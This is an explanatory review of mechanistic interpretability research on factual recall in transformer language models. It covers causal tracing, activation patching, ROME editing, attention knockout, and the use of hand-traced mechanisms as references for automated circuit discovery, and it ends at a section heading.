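# Hand-traced mechanisms of factual recall in transformer language models, and their use as a reference for automated localization

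## How language models recall facts and how researchers trace it

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Many models complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". That word isn't in the prompt, so the fact must be stored somewhere in the network's parameters, the numbers set during training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal computations, try to find where the fact is stored and how it gets from there to the output.

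Researchers split a fact into three parts. The subject is who or what the fact is about (Michael Jordan), the relation is what is being asked about the subject (plays the sport of), and the attribute is the answer (basketball). The prompt gives the subject and the relation, and the model has to produce the attribute as its next token. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the attribute is "Apple". They kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, so their results cover only successful recall. They treated the predicted token as the attribute even if it was only a fragment of the word, such as "Wash" for "Washington".

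### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens and assigns each one a vector, its embedding. From then on there is one vector per token position, and every layer of the network adds something to it. That running vector is the residual stream. For a single position, Geva and colleagues write the step through layer l as

x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

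where x is the residual stream, a(l) is the output of the layer's attention heads and m(l) is the output of its MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron). The equation leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling of the vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, make the same simplification, on the ground that for a fixed input the rescaling mostly just reweights what each component contributes.

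The final vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of every attention head and MLP layer, which is why researchers can try to credit a prediction to individual components. After the last layer, an output map turns the vector at the last position into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

An MLP layer computes m(l) at a position from the vector at that position alone. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. People suspected early on that MLP layers hold facts because matrices can store associations. Kowshik and Feucht (2024), in *Factual Association*, explain the idea with a construction that goes back to the 1970s. It uses key vectors of length one, all at right angles to each other, pairs each key k with a value v, and adds up the products v·kᵀ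 into one matrix M. Multiplying M by the third key gives the third value, because every other term is zero. If there are more keys than dimensions, they cannot all be at right angles, and retrieval becomes approximate. For factual recall, the key would be a vector that stands for Michael Jordan and the value a vector that stands for what the training text contained about him.

An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query from the vector at the current position and a key from the vector at each position. How well the query matches each key determines that position's weight, except that a mask sets the weights on later positions to zero. The head then takes a weighted sum of projections of the vectors, multiplies it by another matrix, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of this research, has twelve layers,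 each with twelve attention heads and one MLP.

So a(l) is the only term in the update that can bring in information from another position. The model makes its prediction at the last token, "of", whose embedding has nothing to do with basketball, so anything the last position holds about Jordan must have come through attention. "Jordan" is also the only token of the subject at which the model can combine the whole name, since the vector at "Michael" cannot depend on later tokens. The architecture leaves the order of events open. The model could look up the sport at "Jordan" and move the answer to the end, move the name to the end and look up the sport there, or divide the work in some other way.

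### Enrichment, then extraction

In the account that researchers assembled between 2022 and 2024, mostly from models that were small even then, the model retrieves many of the subject's attributes before selecting the one it needs. Early MLP layers add these attributes to the vector at the subject's last token. For Jordan, they might include his sport, his team and his nationality. This step is called subject enrichment, or fact lookup. If the prompt names the subject first, the relation can't affect this step, because the causal mask keeps information from "plays the sport of" out of the vector at "Jordan". Information about the relation moves separately to the last token of the prompt. In later layers, attention heads at that token copy the attribute that the relation calls for from "Jordan", a step called attribute extraction. Geva and colleagues formulated this three-step account after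 blocking attention between chosen positions in two models. In their version, some of the extracting heads also store subject–attribute pairs in their own parameters, so lookup and extraction are not fully divided between MLP layers and attention heads.

### Tools that read activations

An activation is an intermediate vector or number the network computes on a given input. The simplest way to read one is vocabulary projection, also called the logit lens, which applies the model's final output map to a vector from the middle of the network. If the vector at "Jordan" in some middle layer gives high scores to "basketball" and "NBA", that is evidence of enrichment. The evidence is weaker in early layers because, as Geva and colleagues concede, the projection only approximates what the vector encodes there.

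Direct logit attribution relies on the fact that the residual stream is a sum of component outputs. The logit of "basketball" is therefore, up to normalisation, a sum with one term per component, so researchers can compute how much a single head raised or lowered it. The method measures only direct contributions, so an early MLP layer that matters because a later head uses its output can score close to zero.

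A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on activations from one layer, for instance to tell basketball players from baseball players. High accuracy shows that the activations contain this information in a simple form, but not that the model uses it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) regard this as the main weakness of probing. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change something inside the network and observe the effect on the output.

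### Tools that change activations

Ablation removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and resample ablation swaps in the value from a run on a different input. The choice matters because the rest of the network may never receive a zero output from that component in normal operation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, treats all three as variants of activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with another and measures how the output changes.

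Standard activation patching requires two prompts and three runs. *PatchLens* (2026) uses this layout to teach the method to non-experts. For example, the clean prompt might be "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and the corrupted prompt "Babe Ruth plays the sport of". Researchers first run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations, then run it on the corrupted prompt as a baseline. In the third run, they use the corrupted prompt again but overwrite the activation at one place, such as the last subject token after layer 5, with the one saved from the clean run. The numbers below are invented, and patch B is the same operation at a place that matters less.

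| Run | Probability of "basketball" | Probability of "baseball" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.80 | 0.02 | 3.69 |
| Corrupted | 0.02 | 0.80 | −3.69 |
| Corrupted, with patch A | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Corrupted, with patch B | 0.11 | 0.71 | −1.86 |

The share recovered is the patched value minus the corrupted value, divided by the clean value minus the corrupted value. For patch A this is (0.41 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or 50 percent. A researcher would repeat the calculation for every layer and position and look for where the share is high.

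Patch B recovers 12 percent when measured by probability and 25 percent when measured by logit difference, which is the logit of "basketball" minus that of "baseball". The two differ because components add to logits, and a fixed addition to a logit changes the probability very little near zero and a lot in the middle of the range. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a case where adding 2 to a logit raises the probability by anything from 1 to 40 percentage points, depending on the baseline. When measures disagree, they trust the logit difference most, but warn that it can also rise merely because a patch has broken the model and reduced its confidence in the wrong answer.

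The direction of the patch also matters. Pasting clean activations into a corrupted run, as above, is called denoising, and it tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Pasting corrupted activations into a clean run is called noising, and it tests whether the activation is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric. Suppose component C needs input from both A and B. Restoring only one of them in a corrupted run does nothing because the other is still wrong, but corrupting either one in a clean run breaks the answer, so only noising finds A and B. If C instead needs input from just one of them, restoring either one recovers the answer, while corrupting only one has no visible effect, so only denoising finds them.

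Networks do contain such backup components. The best-known example comes from indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues traced a circuit for this task by hand in GPT-2 small in 2022. Ablating an important head in that circuit activates a backup head, which does part of the same work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this kind of compensation offset about 70 percent of the loss, making the original head look much less important than it is.

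The choice of corrupted prompt affects which components patching reveals, because patching only reveals components that process the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that process the landmark. Contrasting "in the city of" with "in the country of" finds components that select which attribute to recall, and patching from an Italian translation finds components that process the language. An experiment that changes the subject of a fact can therefore point to different components than one that changes the relation, without either being wrong.

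Causal tracing, introduced by Kevin Meng and colleagues in 2022, is a form of denoising that does not require a second prompt. It adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject and then restores clean activations one place at a time. Using this method, Meng and colleagues singled out MLP layers at the subject's last token. The result depends on the amount of noise. With slightly less than they used, the model can still recover the right answer. Some papers use "causal tracing" for denoising in general, but here it means only the version with added noise.

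Path patching narrows the intervention further. An ordinary patch affects everything downstream, so if patching head A changes the answer, A could be acting on the output directly or through another head, B. Path patching replaces A's output only where it enters one chosen component and leaves every other connection unchanged. Testing every connection this way takes many experiments. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) uses a figure of roughly 32,000 such connections for GPT-2 small.

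Attribution patching reduces the computation by estimating the effect of each patch instead of running the model separately for each one. It multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted activations by the gradient, the rate at which the output measure changes as the activation changes. Barez and colleagues describe the edge-level version, which estimates the effect of every connection from two forward passes and one backward pass. The method treats the network as linear between the two activations, so its estimates are inaccurate where the network is nonlinear over that range.

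### Tracing by hand and localizing by procedure

A hand-traced account describes a mechanism using hypotheses, intermediate states and interventions that people chose. Sawant and Krejčí describe the work as a cycle in which researchers decompose the network, describe what a part might do, and validate that description, starting over when validation fails. A researcher who suspects that the vector at "Jordan" encodes a sport might train a probe for sports, find the layer where its accuracy climbs, and then patch that layer. Much depends on the researcher's judgment, including when to stop.

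Automated localization is a fixed procedure that scores components for their importance to a fact or a task and keeps the top ones. An early example, ACDC (automatic circuit discovery, 2023), works backwards through the network from the output. It patches each connection in turn and deletes it if the output measure changes by less than a preset threshold. The remaining components and connections form a circuit, which supposedly carries out the task. Other procedures use attribution patching to rank all connections and keep the highest-ranked ones.

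Researchers usually score a circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how much of the model's behaviour remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit. Khadka computes this from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The circuit's divergence from the full model's prediction is divided by the divergence of a model with every connection cut, and the result is subtracted from 1. A circuit that reproduces the full model's prediction exactly scores 1, and an empty circuit scores 0.

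Khadka divides circuit research into three steps: choosing a behaviour and a measure, defining the graph of components, and pruning that graph. Automation replaces only the pruning. Khadka writes of a system that learns to prune by reinforcement learning: "We automate the search alone, not the interpretation of what each component computes." People still choose the prompts, the corruption, the measure and often the threshold, and each of these choices can change the result.

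The two kinds of work therefore differ in degree. Causal tracing began as a research tool, and people studied the resulting maps and debated what they meant. Researchers now also use the same sweep to score layers automatically for each fact, and a rule selects the highest-scoring ones, which leaves less to human judgment. Language-model agents also make the distinction less clear. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 a finished circuit and had it work out what each component does. The agent proposed hypotheses and designed its own patching experiments, with about fourteen tool calls per component, rather than following a fixed procedure or having a person choose the interventions.

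### What a reference must have

Faithfulness can be scored without a hand-traced account, but comparing automated methods with one is still useful because the worse of two circuits can get the higher score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of equally large circuits from the same discovery method. In 13 to 24 percent of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score performed worse on held-out data. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports a more extreme case. It tested six algorithms on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, and one returned a circuit with a perfect ablation score that contained none of the heads in the hand-drawn circuit. This result comes from a single task and a single random seed. The algorithm may have gone wrong in a way that the score didn't detect, or it may have found a different set of components that also suffices. Calling the result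 an error requires evidence that the hand-drawn circuit can be trusted.

The first is correctness, meaning that what the reference states about the model has to be true. Published descriptions are not always correct. Haklay and colleagues report that earlier work had labelled one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, as attending to the previous token. Their agent's experiments did not consistently show this, and when they checked 150 samples of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases. The label might still hold on some of the task's prompts, but scoring the agent against it penalizes an observation that was at least partly right.

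A reference also has to be complete. Otherwise, when a method finds a real component that the human analysts missed, the finding is counted as a false positive. Completeness is hard to reach with the tools above, because noising misses backup components and each measure misses different parts of a circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that on IOI, different combinations of method and measure detect different parts of the known circuit, and none recovers all of it. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in behaviour, so some components may still be unidentified.

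The remaining requirement is that the reference be independent of the method under test. Khadka argues that published circuits meet it because people found them without using the system's reward. That is true, but those people relied on activation and path patching, and ACDC automates path patching while attribution patching approximates it. If a hand analysis and an automated one corrupt their prompts in the same way, both can miss the same component and still agree perfectly. Language-model agents may also have been trained on the published answer. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without running any experiment, it listed heads by layer and number, along with their functions. Memory did not explain everything, since the agent's accuracy fell when they scrambled its experimental results heavily enough. But when an agent may remember a famous paper, agreement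 with that paper is poor evidence of discovery.

Researchers can avoid these problems by building small transformers whose circuit is known by construction, which guarantees that the known circuit is correct and complete. However, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports doubts about whether results on such models carry over to networks that learned from data.

Factual recall offers no such certainty, and there is no list of heads to check against. Khadka tested the finished system on seven behaviours, and recall of capital cities was the only one without a published sparse circuit. For facts, hand tracing gives only a kind of component, a token position and a rough range of layers for each step. An automated method would plainly contradict this account if it placed the lookup in late MLP layers at the last token of the prompt, but might not if it preferred layer 6 to layer 4 at the subject's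 last token. How much weight a disagreement carries depends on how correct, complete and independent the account is in the model under study, which has to be determined from the experiments behind it.

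## Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL and the test by editing

The idea that MLP layers at the subject's last token supply the fact comes mainly from causal tracing. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, using GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. As a check, they edited weights at the traced location to see whether the model's answer would change as intended. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared traces and edits fact by fact and found almost no relation between them. That could mean that the traces are wrong, or that editing is a poor way to check them.

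### Three runs of one prompt

GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Causal tracing uses the same three runs as activation patching, but does them all on this one prompt. The clean run uses the prompt unchanged. In the corrupted run, the researchers add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. The model loses much of the information about the subject but still has the relation, because the words "is in downtown" are intact. The probability of "Seattle" therefore falls.

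In the third run, they keep the noise but restore the clean residual stream at one token and one layer. The indirect effect of the restored vector is

IE = P(Seattle, with noise and the vector restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

and the total effect, the whole loss that the noise causes, is the clean probability minus the noisy one. Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a heat map for the prompt.

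Meng and colleagues averaged these maps over 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, with ten samples of noise for each. The correct token had an average probability of 27.0 percent in the clean runs and 8.5 percent in the corrupted ones, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) later compared this automated procedure with choosing layers by hand.

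### Where restoration brings the answer back

Restoring late-layer vectors at the last token of the prompt has a large effect, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there. Meng and colleagues call this region the late site. They also found a region they had not expected, in the middle layers at the subject's last token, which they call the early site. Restoring a single vector there, at layer 15, raised the probability of the right answer by 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of the drop caused by the noise.

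Restoring the whole vector cannot show whether attention heads or MLP layers matter, so the researchers also restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs. Restoring these at a single layer did almost nothing, which suggested to them that the information builds up over many layers. They therefore restored ten neighbouring layers at once. At the subject's last token, the best window of MLP outputs recovered 6.6 percentage points, and the best window of attention outputs recovered 1.6. Attention mattered more at the prompt's last token, where restoring a window of attention outputs centred on layer 32 raised the probability to 16.5 percent.

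An early vector, such as the one at layer 5, might matter because it already contains the fact or because later MLP layers use it to look the fact up. To distinguish these explanations, Meng and colleagues froze the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values and repeated the restoration. Restoring a vector from the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring one from higher layers helped nearly as much as before. Freezing the attention outputs did not produce this difference between lower and higher layers. The vectors in the lowest layers therefore have their effect through the MLP layers above them. This experiment is stronger evidence for a lookup than the windowed results because it restores one vector at a time, though it still relies on the noise.

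Meng and colleagues used these results to propose an early form of the enrichment-and-extraction account, in which the lookup happens in the middle MLP layers. They also conjectured that any fact could be stored equally well in any one of those layers. The traces do not establish the extraction step in detail, and Geva and colleagues tested it the next year by blocking attention.

Some prompts also differ from the average pattern. When GPT-2 XL names the company behind Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows", and "Player" contributes little. The decisive token is "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, and it seems to be "Madame" for the place where Madame de Montesson died. If an automated method chose the first subject token on one of these prompts, it would agree with the trace for that prompt but contradict the general account.

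The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), with peaks at different layers. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first layers at the subject's last token had a more visible effect, and Meng and colleagues acknowledged that attention parameters might play a larger part in storing facts in these two models.

### Writing a new fact into one layer

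Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) changes one fact by changing one matrix. It treats the second matrix of an MLP layer as an associative memory of keys and values. The key k is the layer's internal activation at the subject's last token, averaged over several texts that end in the subject's name. The value v is a vector that the researchers find by optimization: when the MLP layer outputs v at that token, the model gives the new answer, for instance that the Space Needle is in Paris. The edit replaces the matrix W with

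Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

where C summarizes how keys vary over ordinary text and Λ is a vector scaled so that Ŵk = v. Among all the changes that store the new pair, this one disturbs the other stored pairs least.

Meng and colleagues tried the edit at many combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. It worked best at the subject's last token, and it carried over to paraphrases best at layer 18, close to where the causal traces peaked. They also compiled CounterFact, a dataset of false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine", and applied ROME to 7,500 of them. After the edit, the model ranked the false answer above the true one on practically every edited prompt and on 96.4 percent of paraphrases. For similar subjects, which the edit was not supposed to affect, the model ranked the true answer above the false one 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent before any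 edit. They took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

But editing confirms a location only if edits work better there than elsewhere. The sweep over layers supports this only on average across facts. Suppose tracing places one fact at layer 5 and another at layer 17. If those locations are right, the first fact should be easier to change at layer 5 and the second at layer 17. If both change most easily at layer 6, the average results of tracing and editing can still agree, but the traces don't show where to edit either fact.

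### Edit success fact by fact

Hase and colleagues tested this in GPT-J, on 652 CounterFact facts that the model already completed correctly. They traced the MLP layers in windows of five and scored each layer by its largest effect at any token, as a share of the probability lost to noise. Then they edited each fact separately at nine of the 28 layers. Their main measure, the rewrite score, is the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise.

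The layer with the largest tracing effect varied from fact to fact. ROME and MEMIT, its successor for editing many facts at once, had been used to edit layers between 4 and 9, but for many facts the effect was largest in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. At layer 6, the default for ROME in GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects had slightly lower rewrite scores (correlation −0.13). In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. In a regression over all layers, the choice of edited layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

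Inserting a false answer might be the wrong task to compare with tracing, so Hase and colleagues tried four others. In tracing reversal, the edit makes the model give the answer it had given under noise. Fact erasure lowers the probability of the true answer, and fact amplification raises it. Fact forcing also raises that probability, but with noise on the subject, as in causal tracing. The table covers ROME and ordinary fine-tuning restricted to five adjacent layers. For each method, it shows the share of variance in rewrite scores explained by the choice of layer and the additional share explained by the tracing effect.

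| Editing task | ROME: layer alone | ROME: added by tracing | Fine-tuning: layer alone | Fine-tuning: added by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | 94.7% | 0.1% | 77.5% | 0.2% |
| Tracing reversal | 29.4% | 1.5% | 75.1% | 0.1% |
| Fact erasure | 85.7% | 0.0% | 69.8% | 0.2% |
| Fact amplification | 88.0% | 0.0% | 42.4% | 1.1% |
| Fact forcing | 42.2% | 0.3% | 63.4% | 3.2% |

The largest addition, 3.2 percent, came from fact forcing, the task built to resemble causal tracing most closely. Even for that task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by causal tracing.

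One weakness in the main comparison is that ROME hardly ever fails. Its average rewrite score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other layer tested except the last. With so little variation among facts at a given layer, tracing had little to predict, and much of the 94.7 percent probably reflects the poor results at the last layer. But the lack of variation can't fully explain why tracing predicted so little. When Hase and colleagues scored ROME on paraphrases, the choice of layer explained only 27.9 percent of the variance, and tracing still added just 2.4 percent.

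They also checked whether facts are spread across every layer. For 74 of the 652 facts, the tracing effect was concentrated in a few layers, but it predicted edit success no better for those facts. The result held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, with tracing effects measured only at the subject's last token, and with a different localization method that sets activations to zero.

### What a successful edit can prove

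Either the traces are wrong about where most individual facts are stored, or editing success doesn't measure where a model stores a fact. The second is possible because an edit only has to change what reaches the output. ROME optimizes its new value to do this, and a strong enough signal written at one layer may override what the other layers contribute.

Hase and colleagues favour this alternative. They think tracing finds where information about the fact is present during a run, while editing finds where an intervention can change the answer. They hypothesize that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture about the middle layers. If that conjecture is right, an edit at layer 6 should work even for a fact stored at layer 12. The two papers cite the same 2021 study of the language model BERT for opposite claims about how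 plausible the conjecture is. Meng and colleagues cite it for the claim that exchanging layers barely changes a model's behaviour, and Hase and colleagues for the claim that swapping them arbitrarily does great damage.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) directly tests what edits can prove. It studies truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned Llama model, so its result concerns attention heads and a general trait of the model's answers instead of single facts. Linear probes had picked out 16 of the model's 1,024 heads as encoding truthfulness. With a simple intervention, editing those 16 made the answers more truthful, while editing 16 random heads mostly did nothing, which seemed to support the localization. But when Wang and Veitch optimized the edit for each set of heads, random heads did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to the result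 of fine-tuning all the heads. They also tried editing 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and for five of them, editing that head alone was enough.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how patching a chosen direction in the activations can change the output by activating a normally dormant pathway, even if the direction the researchers think they are controlling has no causal link to the output. They connect this to rank-one editing of facts and offer it as an explanation for the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found. An edit could then work by activating a pathway the model does not otherwise use for that fact.

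More recent editing results also suggest that the best layer depends more on the model than on the fact. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited facts at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B with a variant of ROME. On CounterFact in GPT-2 XL, rewrite accuracy was 100 percent with the best layer for each fact and 98.7 percent with one fixed layer for all facts. On WikiBio, a harder dataset, the fixed layer reached 82.6 percent in GPT-2 XL, compared with 68.9 percent for layers chosen by causal tracing. In Gemma3-12B, the figures were 85.4 and 68.2 percent. Datta and colleagues picked the fixed layer by its results on the same test facts, which gave it an advantage, but the gap is wide.

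*Precise Localization of Memories* (2025), by contrast, attributes the problem to localization. It presents a rival method that selects individual neurons, and reports that edits placed by causal tracing tend to alter similar but unrelated facts. The cause could be the choice of layers or the way the older methods change them, and comparing finished editing systems can't fully separate the two.

ROME works at almost any layer, whether or not the trace identifies that layer as important. On balance, then, the mismatch is weak evidence against the traces, and ROME's success is weak evidence for them, which removes much of the support that Meng and colleagues had drawn from editing. The finding about the subject's last token is better supported, since edits there work better on average than edits at other tokens. Hase and colleagues accept this, though they note that a fact-by-fact test of the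 token would be more convincing.

A better edit therefore does not prove that an automated method has localized a fact better. Treating one attribution method's output as the truth would not help either, because the score would then measure only agreement with that method, as *LACUNA* (2026) points out. *LACUNA* provides a testbed in which researchers choose the parameters that will store the knowledge before training the model on the data. This gives a known answer to test against, but it does not show where a model stores facts when nobody has chosen the location.

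### What noise and window size do to the trace

Causal tracing also has weaknesses unrelated to editing. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, reran the factual-recall experiment in GPT-2 XL and changed one choice at a time. They replaced the noise with a second prompt about a different subject, such as "The Colosseum is in" for "The Eiffel Tower is in", over 145 pairs of prompts. Restoring windows of MLP layers at the subject's last token gave a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with replaced subjects. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise.

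They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that did not occur in training. Their evidence comes from the IOI task in GPT-2 small, where certain heads copy the correct name to the output. On clean prompts, these heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. Under noise, their weights on the two names were close, at 0.26 and 0.21, and restoring the heads that normally direct their attention did not fully bring back the normal pattern. When the prompts were corrupted by replacing names instead, the same restoration nearly brought it back. If something similar happens in factual recall, restoring an MLP window may repair damage from the noise as well as supply the fact.

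The difference may also have a more ordinary cause, which is that noise removes more information about the subject than replacing tokens does, and so leaves more for restoration to recover. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous landmarks, so replacing one with the other keeps much of that information in place. Zhang and Nanda do not call the noise results illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks they found sharper peaks with replaced tokens than with noise.

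The output measure affects which token appears to matter. Zhang and Nanda summed the MLP effects over all layers and compared the subject's last token with its middle tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio of last to middle subject tokens, by probability | The same ratio, by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

A ratio below 1 means that the middle tokens had a larger total effect than the last subject token. This happens with noise and logit difference, the measure that Zhang and Nanda generally prefer to probability. It is a more serious problem for the account than a shift of a few layers, because the position at the last subject token is one of the account's central claims.

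Restoring a window of neighbouring layers together also exaggerates the peak. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP layers one at a time, summed the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared the sum with the effect of restoring the same layers together. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as in Meng and colleagues' work, joint restoration gave a peak 1.40 times as high as the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. When layers were restored one at a time, the peak at layer 15 was weak. The layers might jointly compute something that none can compute alone, in which case the larger effect is real, or restoring them together might just keep corrupted information from re-entering between them. Either way, the result applies to the window as a whole, and a ten-layer window covers more than a fifth of GPT-2 XL's layers. Zhang and Nanda advise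 patching single layers first and using windows only where the single effects are small.

### Traces from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit, often with the original settings. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied it to four models, including diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right. All four showed an early site at the subject's last token, mainly in MLP layers, and a late site at the answer position, mainly in attention layers. The pattern extends beyond the GPT family, but the study kept the original relative noise strength and also restored windows of layers, so it does not address Zhang and Nanda's objections.

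Some newer studies change the procedure. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) examines models that send each token through only a few of many MLP blocks. It still adds noise but measures logit difference. It selects layers using one set of facts and tests them on another. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) searches for a small set of components that have a strong joint effect. Tracing one component at a time is the simplest case of this search.

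The layers that causal tracing identifies vary with the kind of knowledge. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that causal effects in GPT-J peaked in layers 2 to 4 for formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule, and in layers 13 to 15 for instances of it. The strongest effects were still at the subject's last token, as they were in two Qwen models and LLaMA-3-8B.

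The layer numbers also vary with the model and its training. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) chose layers 3 to 10 in Gemma-2-2B, where freezing the MLP outputs made the most difference compared with freezing attention. *Moir* (2026) found a peak at layer 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. In the Qwen3 model it tested, the peak was at layer 8 before instruction tuning and at layer 14 afterwards, so a layer number traced in a base model may be wrong even for the chat model built from it.

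## Blocking attention in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J

Causal tracing shows which activations can restore an answer, but not how the information in them reaches the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues studied this by cutting the attention connections between chosen positions and measuring how much this weakened the model's prediction of the answer. They then examined the information in the vectors at either end of those connections. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) calls an account much like theirs the field's "canonical picture".

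### Cutting the connections to the last token

The experiments used 1,209 CounterFact queries that GPT-2 XL answered correctly and 1,199 that GPT-J answered correctly. In the query "Beats Music is owned by", whose answer is "Apple", Geva and colleagues counted every token outside the subject as part of the relation, but treated the last token, "by", separately.

Attention knockout extends the causal mask M, which every head adds to its attention scores before a softmax turns them into weights that sum to one. Normally, the mask is minus infinity only for later positions. To stop position r from attending to position c in layer l, Geva and colleagues set

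M(l, j)[r, c] = −∞ for every head j

A score of minus infinity gives a weight of zero, so no head in that layer can copy anything from c to r. They blocked attention in a window of neighbouring layers at once, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, which is a little under a fifth of each model's layers. In the example, r is the position of "by", and c covers "Beats" and "Music" when blocking the subject or "is" and "owned" when blocking the relation. They moved the window through the network and recorded the relative change in the probability of "Apple".

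Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the relation in earlier layers cut it by 35 to 45 percent. Information therefore seems to reach the prompt's last token from the relation first and from the subject later. Nearly all the information from the subject comes from the subject's last token. When Geva and colleagues let the end of the prompt attend to only that subject token in GPT-2 XL, the prediction usually did not change, whereas letting it attend to only an earlier subject token typically cut the probability by 50 to 100 percent.

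Part of the 60 percent drop has nothing to do with Beats Music. In GPT-like models, blocking attention to the first position of a prompt usually harms the prediction, whatever word is there, and this query begins with the subject. With the first position left open, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40 percent. In GPT-J, blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 lowered the probability by about 20 percent with the first position blocked and by less than 5 percent with it open. This may be partly because the softmax makes the remaining weights sum to one after a knockout, so a head that normally puts most of its weight on the first position copies more from the other positions. But 40 percent may be too low for queries like this one, because keeping the first position open leaves part of the subject's name available. The two peaks were at different layers whether or not the first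 position was blocked, so the order of arrival is more certain than the size of either effect.

### What arrives early

In these experiments, "subject" and "relation" refer to token positions, and a position can hold information about something else. The tokens "is" and "owned" come after "Beats Music" and can attend to it, so the vector at "owned" may already contain information about the company. The knockouts alone therefore can't show that the information leaving "owned" in the early layers is about the relation.

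Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, ran into this problem when they repeated the knockouts in three multilingual models. The non-subject tokens still had influence when the subject's influence began, and in two of the models their influence peaked again in the later layers. The team therefore used activation patching to test what the last token contained. They saved the vector at the last token of "The capital of France is" after a given layer and pasted it into the same layer during a run on "The language spoken in Germany is". If the vector contains only the relation, the model should apply "capital of" to Germany and output "Berlin". If it already contains the answer, the model should output "Paris". Over many such pairs, patches in one range of layers produced answers like "Berlin", and patches in later layers produced answers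 like "Paris". So the last token in these models holds the relation before it holds the answer, even though the knockout curves overlap.

*Beyond Importance* (2026) reports a similar order in GPT-2 small, based on swapping activations between prompts. Swapping the output of attention layer 9 had only a fifth of the effect when the two prompts shared a subject, but almost the full effect when they shared a relation, so that layer mainly carries information about the subject. At the last token, MLP layer 0 responded to the relation. Direct logit attribution, zero ablation and a form of attribution patching ranked this MLP layer only 11th, 9th and 13th among the 24 attention and MLP layers. An automated method that kept only the top few components by one of these scores would miss it.

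### What the subject's vector contains

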